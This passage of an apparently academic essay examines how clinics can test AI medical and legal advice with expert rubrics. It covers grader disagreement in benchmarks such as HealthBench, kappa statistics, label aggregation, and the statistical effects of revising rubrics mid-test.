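Professionals can disagree about what counts as "competent" advice or "the client's interest". Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks whether to try another round of chemotherapy. One doctor thinks a competent answer gives the likely benefit and a clear recommendation. Another thinks it begins by finding out what the patient wants from the time left, and that making a recommendation before then is bad practice. Lawyers who both believe in loyalty to the client can disagree in a similar way when a woman asks how to drop a claim against her brother over their mother's estate. One thinks her interest lies in what she is entitled to, so a good answer urges her to reconsider. The other thinks her interest is whatever she chooses once she understands the consequences.

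On some questions, experts who know the same facts rank the elements of good advice differently, and that is enough for the argument here. Not all of professional competence is contested, since no doctor would defend an answer that gives ten times the correct dose. Gallie also required the rival users of an essentially contested concept to trace it back to an example that they all accept as authoritative, and it is debatable whether medicine or law has one.

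### Advice trades one good against another

Two experts who mean the same thing by "good advice" may still disagree about how much of one benefit to give up for another. The most common conflict is between caution and access. Suppose a young man asks an AI system about chest pain after lifting weights, and one in 200 people with his symptoms has a dangerous condition. Sending everyone with these symptoms to hospital catches every dangerous case but causes 199 unnecessary visits for each one. A doctor who passes only this answer is treating a missed case as worse than 199 unnecessary visits. A colleague who prefers to have the man rest and watch for particular symptoms is treating it as less bad than that, perhaps because the emergency department is already overcrowded. Both accept the figure of one in 200, so better medical data would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

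A similar conflict arises when a tenant asks whether she can withhold rent over a broken boiler. "Speak to a lawyer" is cautious but doesn't help someone who can't afford one. A specific answer might be right for nine tenants in ten and put the tenth at risk of eviction. Some lawyers would fail the specific answer because of that risk, and others would fail the cautious one because the specific answer would have helped most tenants.

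Thoroughness and brevity also conflict. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, one dietitian wanted advice on Crohn's disease to include a formula for daily fluid intake based on body weight, while a lay participant wanted a basic explanation of the disease and its effects. An answer could include both, but it would be longer. *MedRealMM* (2026) is a benchmark built from online medical consultations in China. Its criteria limit the length of answers because the platform, JD Health, limits the length of its doctors' replies. Another platform could reasonably balance thoroughness and brevity differently.

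### New answers raise new cases

A rubric can only cover the kinds of answer its writers can imagine. Suppose doctors write a rubric for questions about painkillers that requires every answer to recommend a drug and a dose. A newer system replies to one question by asking whether the patient is pregnant. This reply fails because it contains no recommendation, although many doctors would call it the best reply so far. Or suppose a legal rubric checks whether advice about a deposit is correct, and a system drafts a letter to the landlord and offers to send it. The rubric has no criterion for whether a system should do that. In both cases, the writers could not easily have foreseen the question, because it arose only with the new behaviour.

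Shankar and colleagues argue that some criteria depend on the outputs graders have seen, so replacing the model may mean asking people to rethink their criteria. They compare grading to the work of courts, where new cases keep arriving and the standards are never fully settled.

### How much would more piloting help?

One could object that the clinic has simply prepared badly. Its graders could practise on a few hundred answers, discuss their differences and rewrite the rubric before the real test. This objection has merit. In *MedRealMM*, a language model drafts a rubric for each case from the original doctor's reply, and physicians revise it in rounds until none of them asks for a change. They add missing considerations and remove criteria tied too closely to the original reply, since several different answers may be acceptable. So such preparation can reach an end, but it ends when these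 particular physicians are satisfied with the rubric for this particular case.

Shankar and colleagues doubted that their participants would have settled on fixed criteria after another hour or two, because the criteria had changed to suit the outputs. Their study was too short to test this. The behaviour of the Attune users suggests that this drift slows down when people work on a fixed set of documents.

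Piloting works well for unforeseen cases if the difficulties recur, and much less well if they are varied and individually rare. Suppose that a fifth of a system's answers raise some unusual point that needs a decision, and that there are 20 such points, all equally common. With no pilot, about 36 answers in a 181-case test would raise one. After a pilot of 300 answers, the graders will have met nearly all the points, and only about two test answers will raise one they haven't seen. If there are 200 points instead, the same pilot leaves about 27 such answers, and the clinic would need to pilot 3,000 answers to reduce that to about two.

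Practice alone may not improve grading much, either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged a chatbot's answers in successive rounds. Over the first two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They mixed up criteria and tended to judge credibility by the number of sources instead of checking that the sources were genuine and relevant. Better training could correct such mistakes. A pilot can also do harm if graders come to treat a system's habits as normal. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any output and review the outputs afterwards, which at least leaves a record of what they thought beforehand.

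More piloting will not remove the disagreement between the two doctors about chest pain, or between the two lawyers about the woman's claim. After grading 300 answers together, the experts may understand each other better and find that they agree about most of them. For the rest, the clinic can choose one view as a fixed criterion that graders can apply consistently. But the clinic has then settled the criterion by a decision, and an expert who holds the other view can still have good reasons for it.

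### From concept to definition to rubric

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe where such decisions belong. They argue that evaluating AI systems resembles measurement in the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a four-level framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first level is a broad concept, with all the meanings that people attach to it. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition of what they will observe, then develop instruments from it, such as instructions for graders and rules for combining marks. Finally, they use the instruments to produce measurements.

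To identify text that demeans social groups, for example, researchers must first choose which groups to consider and which patterns of language count, such as comparing a group to animals. They then write guidelines with examples, train the people who will apply them, and run pilot studies to find ambiguities.

The same steps apply to the parent's question about an ear infection. The broad concept is safe advice. One doctor defines it as advice that keeps this child's risk of complications as low as possible, which favours immediate antibiotics. The other also counts the side effects of antibiotics and the spread of resistant bacteria, which favours waiting two days. The doctors disagree about how to define the concept. Suppose the clinic adopts the second definition and writes a rubric that requires an answer to say when the parent should return. Graders may then disagree about whether "come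 back if you're worried" is enough. This disagreement is mostly about the wording of the rubric, and a pilot will probably expose it and help to resolve it.

The line between defining good advice and measuring it is not perfectly clear. Wallach and colleagues note that people can also dispute how to turn a definition into an instrument, and that practical problems often lead researchers to revise the definition. Criteria drift can happen in either the definition or the instrument. The doctor who decided that a list of warning signs must be usable may only have clarified his rubric, or he may have changed his mind about what makes advice safe.

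According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often build a measuring instrument without first defining the concept it is meant to measure. Each grader then has to use their own definition, and a disagreement of principle between graders can look like careless marking. They mention two benchmarks for stereotypes whose paid annotators had to rely on their own understanding of the term, and may have disagreed about whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

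If the definition is written down separately, people without technical training, such as patients and tenants, could argue about it. Lay participants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues raised practical concerns, such as the cost of recommended foods, that differed from the experts' priorities.

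## How much do doctors and lawyers disagree about the same answer?

Several research groups have had doctors or lawyers grade the same answers independently. Their results show fairly clearly how often competent graders disagree, but the reasons are much less clear.

### Doctors marking AI answers

The largest set of such marks comes from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 test conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025, with 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it.

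Physicians also marked replies themselves, using 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, given by 186 physicians. For each mark, a physician read a conversation and a reply and decided whether the reply met one criterion. Exactly two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion in 94% of cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. They disagreed most often, in 30% of cases, when judging whether a reply asked for the information it needed. For criteria about emergency referrals, they disagreed in 26% of cases.

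A successor, *HealthBench Professional*, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. Three or more physicians write and adjudicate the rubrics in three phases. This process gives graders a single standard for each task, but physicians outside the group may disagree with it.

### Raw agreement and kappa

If two physicians split in 22.5% of cases, their raw agreement is 77.5%. This sounds better than it is, because the physicians passed 77% of replies. Two graders who each passed 77% of replies at random, without reading them, would still agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

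κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The calculation is rough because it gives every physician the same pass rate. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a range of 55% to 75% from HealthBench's own evaluation. Those figures probably come from a score that gives passes and failures equal weight, which makes it lower than raw agreement when most marks are passes.

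The correction matters more in an acceptance test, where failures are rare. Suppose two doctors each fail 5 answers out of 100, but only 2 of those answers are the same. They agree on 94 answers, yet each rejects 3 that the other accepts, and kappa is 0.37. If they shared three failures instead of two, raw agreement would rise only to 96%, but kappa would rise to 0.58. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two legal annotators rated text written by a language model, warns that kappa becomes unstable when most items get the same rating. For a clinic, the most useful figure may be a simple count of how many of the first doctor's failed answers the second doctor also failed.

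### Doctors reviewing doctors

Doctors disagreed about the quality of care long before there were AI answers to grade. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors: Preventability Is in the Eye of the Reviewer*, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer (2001) had 14 trained internists review the records of 111 patients who died in American veterans' hospitals and judge whether better care could have prevented each death. Most records had several reviewers. With two reviewers per record, the reliability of the ratings was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

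Later estimates still vary widely. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, cite studies that put preventable deaths at 6% to 27% of hospital deaths, although some of that range must reflect differences between hospitals. The British government planned to rank English hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, objected partly because reviewers cannot reliably say whether any one death was avoidable.

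Pathologists also disagree, even though they look at the tissue itself rather than a record. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' agreement on breast biopsies was 75%, and only 48% on atypia, the borderline category between harmless and cancerous.

### Lawyers marking legal answers

The legal evidence is thinner. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and programs grade legal writing, lists 19 studies that used automatic graders, and seven of them give no figure for the reliability of the human marks. Much of the material is exam scripts, and very little is advice to a client.

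In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys checked 45 AI-written answers to legal research questions against 341 rubric items. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the items, which implies that all three agreed on about three quarters. Kappa was 0.64, well above the rough figure for HealthBench. But *Legal Research Bench* included only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. It left out strategy, client counselling and judgment under uncertainty, where the two lawyers disagreed about the woman's claim against her brother. Agreement on ordinary legal advice is therefore likely to be lower.

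*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, written by 182 professionals, with 10 to 30 criteria for each task. Other experts reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. But when two experts used such criteria to mark answers to 101 of the tasks, kappa was only 0.59. Experts nearly always agreed that a criterion belonged in the rubric, but they disagreed more often about whether an answer met it. The published kappa covers law and finance together.

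In Yang, Chen and colleagues' *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys used detailed rubrics to score AI-written work on 30 tasks typical of large law firms. The researchers had prompted the model to produce work at three levels of quality. The attorneys' rubric scores barely reproduced the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match. The table shows how much the attorneys agreed with each other, alongside results from other studies.

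| What the experts marked | Graders | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law-school essays, no scoring guide (1968) | 17 professors | 0.58 | Nagl |
| German case solutions | 3 reviewers | 0.63 | Nagl |
| AI answers to Swiss law exams | 3 experts | 0.49 | Nagl |
| AI work on 30 law-firm tasks, with rubrics | practising attorneys | 0.44 | Nagl |
| AI answers to 101 law and finance tasks, with rubrics | 2 experts | 0.59 | Akyürek and colleagues |
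| AI answers to legal research questions, with rubrics | 3 attorneys | 0.64 | Drozdov and colleagues |

The studies use different measures (1 is perfect agreement in all of them), so small differences between rows mean little. As a concrete example, Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 mock-exam scripts, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. In another study, the gap was 5.3 points without a detailed points scheme and 2.9 with one.

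Some legal studies report much better agreement. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers agreed very closely when they used rubrics based on court judgments. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers, who were not necessarily lawyers, reached a kappa of 0.88 with an official answer in front of them. In both studies, a court or agency had already decided the right answer, whereas clients usually ask for advice before anyone has decided.

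### Slips, missing information and disputes

Two graders can disagree because one made a mistake. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which covers the Brazilian bar exam, lists misread handwriting, tiredness and confusion from the large number of scripts among the causes of marking errors. The simplest way to look for mistakes is to have graders mark the same answers again some weeks later without seeing their earlier marks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same slides twice gave the same diagnosis for only 53% of the atypia cases. If a grader contradicts their own earlier mark, a colleague's disagreement with that mark is weak evidence of a dispute. No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the 22.5% comes from such inconsistency.

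Graders may also disagree because they assume different facts. A parent who asks about a child's ear infection may not give the child's age, and one doctor may picture a baby while another pictures a seven-year-old. HealthBench's physicians had separately labelled many conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders split in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and in 13% of cases with no such uncertainty. The remedy is to supply the missing fact and have both doctors grade the answer again.

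Graders also split in 13% of cases where the medical evidence itself was unsettled, so this uncertainty made no difference to how often they disagreed. That seems to count against the view that doctors disagree mainly because medicine is uncertain. Doctors can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should say so. The two doctors who disagreed about the young man's chest pain accepted the same odds but weighed caution against access differently. The labels do not capture differences of that kind, and HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria probably leave out many of the most contentious ones. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

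The clearest evidence of a dispute comes from law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 answers to three questions, with the same official marking rules and model answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that can handle scores and several graders, was 0.75 for two of the questions but only 0.36 for all three.

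The third question was about when a director's act binds a company. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but did not cite the good-faith exception that decides the case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. All three examiners agreed that the conclusion was correct. The marking rules award 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but do not cover a missing provision. The strict examiner gave all three answers low marks, so a slip is unlikely.

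These are only three answers, though, and the examiners did not discuss them. If they had, they might have quickly agreed on how to read the rules, which would mean that vague wording caused the disagreement. A study could test this by asking each grader to write down reasons before any discussion. "I missed the second paragraph" would suggest a slip, "I assumed she was pregnant" missing information, and "I saw that, but it matters less than the delay" a dispute. The graders would then discuss the answers they split on and mark them again in private, so that junior graders need not defer to senior ones. The remaining splits would be the best available measure of real disputes, though some graders may have given way to be agreeable.

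### What disagreement does to the 181-case plan

In HealthBench, when one physician passed a reply on a criterion, a second physician failed it about 15% of the time. For the attorneys who marked the legal research answers, the figure is about 12%. Many of those AI answers had real faults, so a competent professional should do better, and 8% seems a reasonable guess for the share of a competent professional's answers that an expert drawn at random would reject.

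With a rejection rate of 8%, this professional would be expected to fail 14 or 15 of the clinic's 181 cases. The plan allows at most 4 failures, and the professional would have a 0.09% chance of passing, even if many of their colleagues would have given every one of the rejected answers. Failing the same test therefore does not show that an AI system is worse than a competent doctor.

The second effect depends on how many graders share the work. Suppose that five graders mark about 36 answers each, and that some are stricter than others. Two answers that go to the same strict grader are both more likely to fail, so they provide less information than two answers marked by different people. If ρ is the correlation between marks by the same grader, and m is the number of answers each one marks, then n answers carry as much information as

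n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05 this is 181/2.76, or about 66. More cases help only up to a point, because with five graders the figure can never exceed 5/0.05, or 100, however many answers they mark. Twenty graders marking nine answers each would bring 181 cases up to about 129.

A correlation of 0.05 may be too high, because differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks in HealthBench. At that level, 181 cases provide about as much information as 98 independent ones. The small share also means that replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would leave most of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

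The loss of information weakens the clinic's guarantee considerably. If graders' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for rates that vary between people, with ρ = 0.05, the plan's chance of accepting a system that the average expert would fail in 5% of cases rises from 4.9% to about 17%. This happens mainly because the five graders sometimes happen to be lenient. The chance of rejecting a system with a 1% failure rate rises from 3.6% to about 11%. These higher error rates matter only if the clinic wants to make a claim about experts in general. If it assigns the answers to the five graders at random and claims only that the system meets their average standard, the original error rates still hold.

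### Looking for a hidden true mark

If several graders label each answer, a clinic can try to work out which labels are mistakes. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They assumed that each answer has one true, unobserved label and that each grader has their own error rate. The method starts with a provisional label for each answer, such as the majority's choice. It estimates how often each grader departs from these labels, then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to graders who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

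This works well for slips. Suppose the competent professional's answers are all sound, and each grader wrongly rejects 8% of them at random. A majority vote of three graders would reject only 1.8% of the answers, and the professional would pass the 181-case test 77% of the time. With five graders, the professional would almost always pass. Dawid and Skene's method can do better than a majority vote when some graders are more careful than others.

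Now suppose the rejections come from a dispute. A third of experts reject 24% of the professional's answers and have a reason for doing so, while the other two thirds accept every answer. A randomly chosen expert still rejects 8%. With a large enough panel, the method labels every answer acceptable, treats the objectors as error-prone and reports a failure rate of zero. If two thirds of experts object to 12% of the answers, a randomly chosen expert still rejects 8%, but the method reports a failure rate of 12%. The professional therefore always passes when the objectors are the minority and practically never when they are the majority.

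The method assumes that each answer has one true label and that every departure from it is an error, so it cannot show that the minority is right or that neither side is mistaken. Applied to the Thai scripts, it would probably rate the strict examiner as unreliable on the three answers that the rules didn't cover. If two of the three examiners had read the rules strictly, it would have rated the lenient one as unreliable instead.

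A stable average from a large panel does not resolve the disagreement either. Nagl reports that the average mark of the 17 law professors had a reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.58 for a single professor. Another 17 professors from the same pool would therefore have produced nearly the same averages. But if a third of the professors object to an answer, large panels will also give it much the same average each time, and that does not show that the objections are wrong.

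## What happens to the guarantee if the criteria change during the test?

The calculations so far have assumed a fixed rubric, but the rubric may well change during a test, because graders find new criteria as they read. If the clinic uses the new rubric to re-mark answers it has already graded, the chance of false acceptance can rise several times over. If it uses the new rubric only for unread answers, the calculation remains valid, but the conclusion may not apply to the final rubric.

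### Re-marking old answers

Suppose a clinic marks the same sample under five versions of its rubric and reports the most favourable result. Under each version, the system fails too often and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the five results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. In practice the versions overlap, so the chance is usually lower. If half of the failures under each version are also failures under the other four, a system that fails in 5% of cases has about a 17% chance of passing the 181-case plan at least once.

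The clinic can cause the same problem with a single revision. Suppose a system fails in 5% of cases, through so many different rare faults that no two failures in the sample are alike. The graders look at the failures and excuse up to two of them as too minor to count. This barely changes the system's true failure rate, since each fault is rare, but the system can now pass with up to six failures instead of four. Its chance of passing rises from 4.9% to 19.5%.

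Re-marking answers under new criteria can change many verdicts. Liu (*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, 2026) re-marked saved records from a customer service benchmark for AI agents after its maintainers revised the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. The new criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and reversed the ranking of two models. At that rate, re-marking the clinic's 181 answers would change about 17 verdicts, and the test allows only four failures.

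Verdicts can change even when the rubric stays the same. AI graders marked 242 spreadsheets three times with a rubric that Hasanbeig and colleagues had repaired, and the verdict varied for 9.5% of them. A clinic that re-marks only the failed answers will therefore turn some failures into passes by chance, but no passes into failures.

Adding criteria is safer than relaxing them. Suppose the graders add a criterion whenever they notice a fault the rubric missed, never remove one, and re-mark every answer under the final rubric. Every fault in the sample then counts, so the number of failures is the same as it would be under a complete rubric containing every criterion these graders would ever add. The complete rubric is at least as strict as the final one, so a system that fails too often under the final rubric also does under the complete one. Its chance of having four failures or fewer is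 still at most 4.9%.

This protection increases false rejections. A system that fails in 1% of cases under the original rubric and 3% under the complete one passes 36.5% of the time instead of 96.4%. The argument also requires graders to ignore the running total of failures. It no longer holds if they add criteria freely while the system has one failure but excuse a new fault once it has four.

### Using the new rubric only for unread answers

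Now suppose the clinic keeps the old marks and applies a new rubric only to later answers. The gambler from the discussion of sequential tests can keep betting with the same fortune. Each bet concerns one answer, marked under a rubric that the clinic chose before anyone read that answer. If the system's failure rate under that rubric is 5% or more, the bet gives the gambler no advantage, whatever happened earlier and however the clinic chose the rubric. So if the rate is at least 5% under every rubric the clinic uses, the gambler still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

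Not every e-process has this property. The 2026 paper *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* distinguishes plain anytime validity, which can be read as assuming that the process producing the data is fixed, from a stricter kind that allows the process to change during the test. The clinic's gambler meets the stricter condition because each bet is fair given everything before it. An e-process that compares all the results with one constant failure rate may not meet it, and could grow just because the rate changes.

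The housing lawyer added a criterion after reading an answer that told a tenant to stop paying rent. She may fail that answer, although it passed the rubric in force when she read it, because an extra failure only lowers the gambler's fortune. But if an answer fails the old rubric and she then decides that the criterion it failed was too harsh, she may not change that failure to a pass.

After such changes, a fortune of $20 is evidence only that the system's failure rate was acceptable under at least one of the rubrics used, which need not be the last. Suppose 60 answers in a row pass under an early, lenient rubric, raising the gambler's $1 to $11.88. The clinic then adopts the stricter rubric it means to use, under which the system fails 10% of cases. The system still has a 25% chance of passing the next 13 cases, which would raise the fortune past $20 and lead the clinic to accept it.

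*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between what a valid test proves and what people may conclude from it. In its framework, an auditor looks for groups of cases on which an AI system performs badly, choosing each new case based on earlier results. The system passes when the evidence refutes the claim that every group the auditor picks from some point on is below the required standard, so a pass shows only that at least one of these groups met the standard. In simulations, auditors with weak search strategies often passed systems that did perform badly on some group. Zhou and colleagues call this result mathematically correct but say it could be misread as a sign of robustness.

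They also prove that if the auditor may keep searching until a planned number of cases have been tested, no valid test can pass the system before then more often than the test's error rate allows. Their auditors change the cases, not the rubric, but similar reasoning seems to apply to rubric changes. If the clinic may still adopt any rubric, results under earlier rubrics give no upper limit on the failure rate under the final one.

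### The average over the rubrics in force

The clinic can also make a claim about the average failure rate across all the answers marked so far, each judged by the rubric in use at the time. The gambler's $20 already supports this claim if the gambler always bets the same share of the fortune. Suppose the failure rate is zero for half of the answers and 10% for the other half, an average of 5%. Each bet then multiplies the fortune by an average of 1.042 in the first group and 0.958 in the second, and the product of the two is 0.998, just below 1. Any mixture of rates that averages 5% or more gives the gambler no advantage over the whole run. But a gambler who bets a larger share under a lenient rubric than under a strict one can reach $20 even when the average failure rate is too high.

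More general methods estimate the average directly. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give a range for it that is valid at every moment, however the underlying rate drifts. Their method works for any score between 0 and 1, so it would cover a rubric with part marks. They note that most earlier work, including the tightest comparable formula, assumes a constant rate. The 2018 paper *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* did not need that assumption. With its formula, the clinic would need roughly 350 to 400 answers to show that a system with a 1% failure rate is below 5%, compared with 122 on average for the gambler. Chugg and Ramdas's formula is tighter except at extremely large sample sizes.

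The average failure rate describes the answers already tested, but a clinic buying a system needs to know how it will perform on future patients. If the system in the earlier example fails in 1% of cases under the lenient rubric, its average over the 73 answers is 2.6%. That figure is correct for the test, but 10% of the answers future patients receive will fail the final rubric. The average is more useful when no single rubric is the target. For example, a hospital that updates its standards every year may want to report how often the system met the standards in force at the time.

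### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to treat all the earlier grading as a pilot and restart on fresh cases with the final rubric. The gambler goes back to one dollar and needs 73 more clean answers, so the clinic in the example above would grade at least 133 answers in total instead of 73.

Each restart also gives a bad system another chance to pass, as repeated entries by a developer do. The same problem arises when developers keep updating medical software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) considers two plausible policies that test every update at the same fixed error level, one comparing it with the original version and the other with the version currently in use. Neither policy controls the error rate over the whole series of updates.

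A clinic that expects revisions can divide its 5% allowance among the versions of the rubric. With five versions, each gets 1%, and the gambler must turn $1 into $100, which takes 112 clean answers. The clinic can also assign 2.5% to the first version and half as much to each later version as to the one before it. The total then never exceeds 5%, so the clinic doesn't need to fix the number of revisions in advance. The first version needs 90 clean answers, the second 107 and the third 124.

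*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written partly by US Food and Drug Administration staff, shows how to avoid some of the extra testing that comes from splitting the error allowance. Its method tests successive changes to a medical algorithm on the same data, and when one change passes, its share of the allowance moves to later ones. To see why this is valid, suppose the clinic gives 2.5% to each of two rubrics and the system passes under the first. If that pass was correct, the clinic has made no error yet and can use the full 5% on the second rubric. If it was wrong, the clinic has already made a false acceptance, and another doesn't raise the chance of making at least one, which is what the 5% limits. The second rubric therefore needs 73 clean answers instead of 90.

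The clinic can also list its candidate rubrics before the test and keep a separate gambler for each. With K rubrics, each gambler's target is K/0.05 dollars, or $200 for ten rubrics. A bad system has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching $200 under any one rubric, so the chance of a false acceptance under at least one of the ten is at most 5%. Because this limit covers all ten rubrics, the clinic may choose the final one after seeing all the results and re-mark old answers under it. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) similarly uses separate e-processes to choose among settings of a model.

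| Plan | Fortune needed | Clean answers needed | Average number of cases for a system with a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rubric | $20 | 73 | 122 |
| Five versions, equal shares | $100 | 112 | about 187 |
| Ten listed rubrics | $200 | 129 | about 215 |
| 1,024 listed rubrics | $20,480 | 241 | about 400 |

The figures for the five versions count only answers marked under the version that the system finally passes. The last row can arise in practice, because a clinic that is unsure whether to include each of ten criteria has 1,024 possible rubrics. The doctor marks each answer once on each criterion, and a program works out the verdict for each rubric. Doubling the number of rubrics adds only about 17 to the number of clean answers needed.

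Sometimes a list of rubrics doesn't require a higher bar. Suppose the ten rubrics run from lenient to strict, and every answer that fails one also fails all the stricter ones. A gambler betting under a stricter rubric can then never be richer than one betting under a more lenient rubric. So if the system passes under any rubric by which it fails too often, it also passes under the most lenient such rubric. The gambler for that rubric has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, so the bar can stay at $20 for all ten.

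### Changes of endpoint in clinical trials

Drug trials face a similar problem when researchers want to change the primary endpoint, the main outcome by which they judge the treatment, such as survival after a year. According to the international guideline on trial statistics, ICH E9 (1998), it is almost always unacceptable to redefine the primary endpoint after unblinding, when researchers learn who received which treatment, because the resulting bias is hard to assess. The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials allows for choosing the primary endpoint from interim results, but the agency expects researchers to plan the choice beforehand and correct the analysis for it. The list of K rubrics follows the same approach.

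Researchers running a blinded trial have more freedom to change the criteria before unblinding, because the pooled results don't show which treatment is ahead. A more lenient endpoint also applies to both groups of patients, so it doesn't automatically favour the new treatment. A clinic testing a single system has neither protection. Anyone who reads the answers can see roughly how well the system is doing, and a more lenient rubric can only help it pass.

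### Criteria that were on no list

None of these lists helps if it leaves out a criterion the clinic turns out to need. Suppose the clinic listed ten rubrics for advice on painkillers, and then the system offers to order the drug. If no listed rubric covers such offers, the $200 bar provides no guarantee for a new rubric that covers them. The clinic can add the new criterion and start again on fresh cases, using whatever error allowance it has reserved.

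In principle, the clinic could list every criterion that anyone might write. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a counting argument for this approach. If everything an analyst has learned from the data fits into k bits, the analyst has at most 2ᵏ different ways to proceed, and the chance of error rises by at most that factor. There are 10³⁰ ways to write ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and a clinic would need 1,748 clean answers to allow for all of them. The calculation also assumes that every wording has a fixed meaning. The doctor who decided that a list of warning signs counts only if a worried patient could use it changed the meaning of his criterion, possibly without changing its wording.

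The reusable holdout, developed by Dwork and colleagues, limits what analysts learn from the test data. Analysts explore one set of data freely and can query a second, hidden set only through a program. When they propose a finding, the program compares its value in the two sets. If the values are close, the program returns the one from the open data. Otherwise, it returns the hidden value with random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget of corrections.

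A simulation with random labels, which no method could predict more than 50% of the time, showed the need for a reusable holdout. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set of 10,000 cases both to help choose 500 variables and to test the resulting classifier measured an accuracy of over 63%, while the reusable holdout gave accurate estimates. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) presents the method as an alternative to fixing the whole analysis beforehand, which Hardt considers too restrictive for most modern data analysis.

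The method of Dwork and colleagues needs far too many cases for the clinic. By the formula in their main theorem, answering five questions to within four percentage points, with 95% confidence and one correction, would take nearly six million. They did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their experiment worked with much less data. But Feng and colleagues say that existing methods with such guarantees need immensely large datasets.

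The clinic can still hide the test data. One group of graders could discuss an open set of answers and revise the rubric as often as it liked. A separate group would apply each version to a sealed set and tell the first group only whether the system had passed. Since testing ends with the first pass, the first group learns nothing from the sealed answers except that the system failed under earlier versions. Five attempts on the same sealed answers then cost no more than five listed rubrics, at $100 each.

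This arrangement works only if the second group applies the rubric as written. If an answer advises a tenant to stop paying rent and no criterion forbids that advice, the grader has to pass the answer. The grader can report the problem to the first group, but then the people who wrote the rubric have learned something from the sealed set, and the clinic needs fresh answers to test the corrected version.

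## Can one test satisfy people who hold conflicting criteria?

Sealed answers and fresh cases control a clinic's chance of error while its graders are still deciding on their criteria. These methods don't help once the graders have settled on conflicting criteria. The clinic must then find a rule that combines the criteria into one verdict, or publish several verdicts.

The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of the system. Suppose the experts fall into two camps, each with its own criterion. The larger camp, two thirds of the experts, rejects 1% of a system's answers. The stricter camp, the remaining third, rejects 5%, including everything the larger camp rejects. All the experts apply their criteria without error. The table shows how often this system passes under different rules when tested with the 181-case plan, which allows at most four failures.

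| Rule | Chance of passing | What a pass certifies |
|---|---|---|
| The system must pass a separate test by each camp's criterion | 4.9% | Each camp would reject under 5% of answers |
| An answer fails only if both camps reject it | 96% | Under 5% of answers are unacceptable to both camps |
| An answer fails if at least seven of twelve randomly chosen experts reject it | 92% | Such panels would reject under 5% of answers |
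| The clinic publishes one verdict per camp | 96% for the larger camp, 4.9% for the smaller | Nothing overall |

### Passing every camp's test

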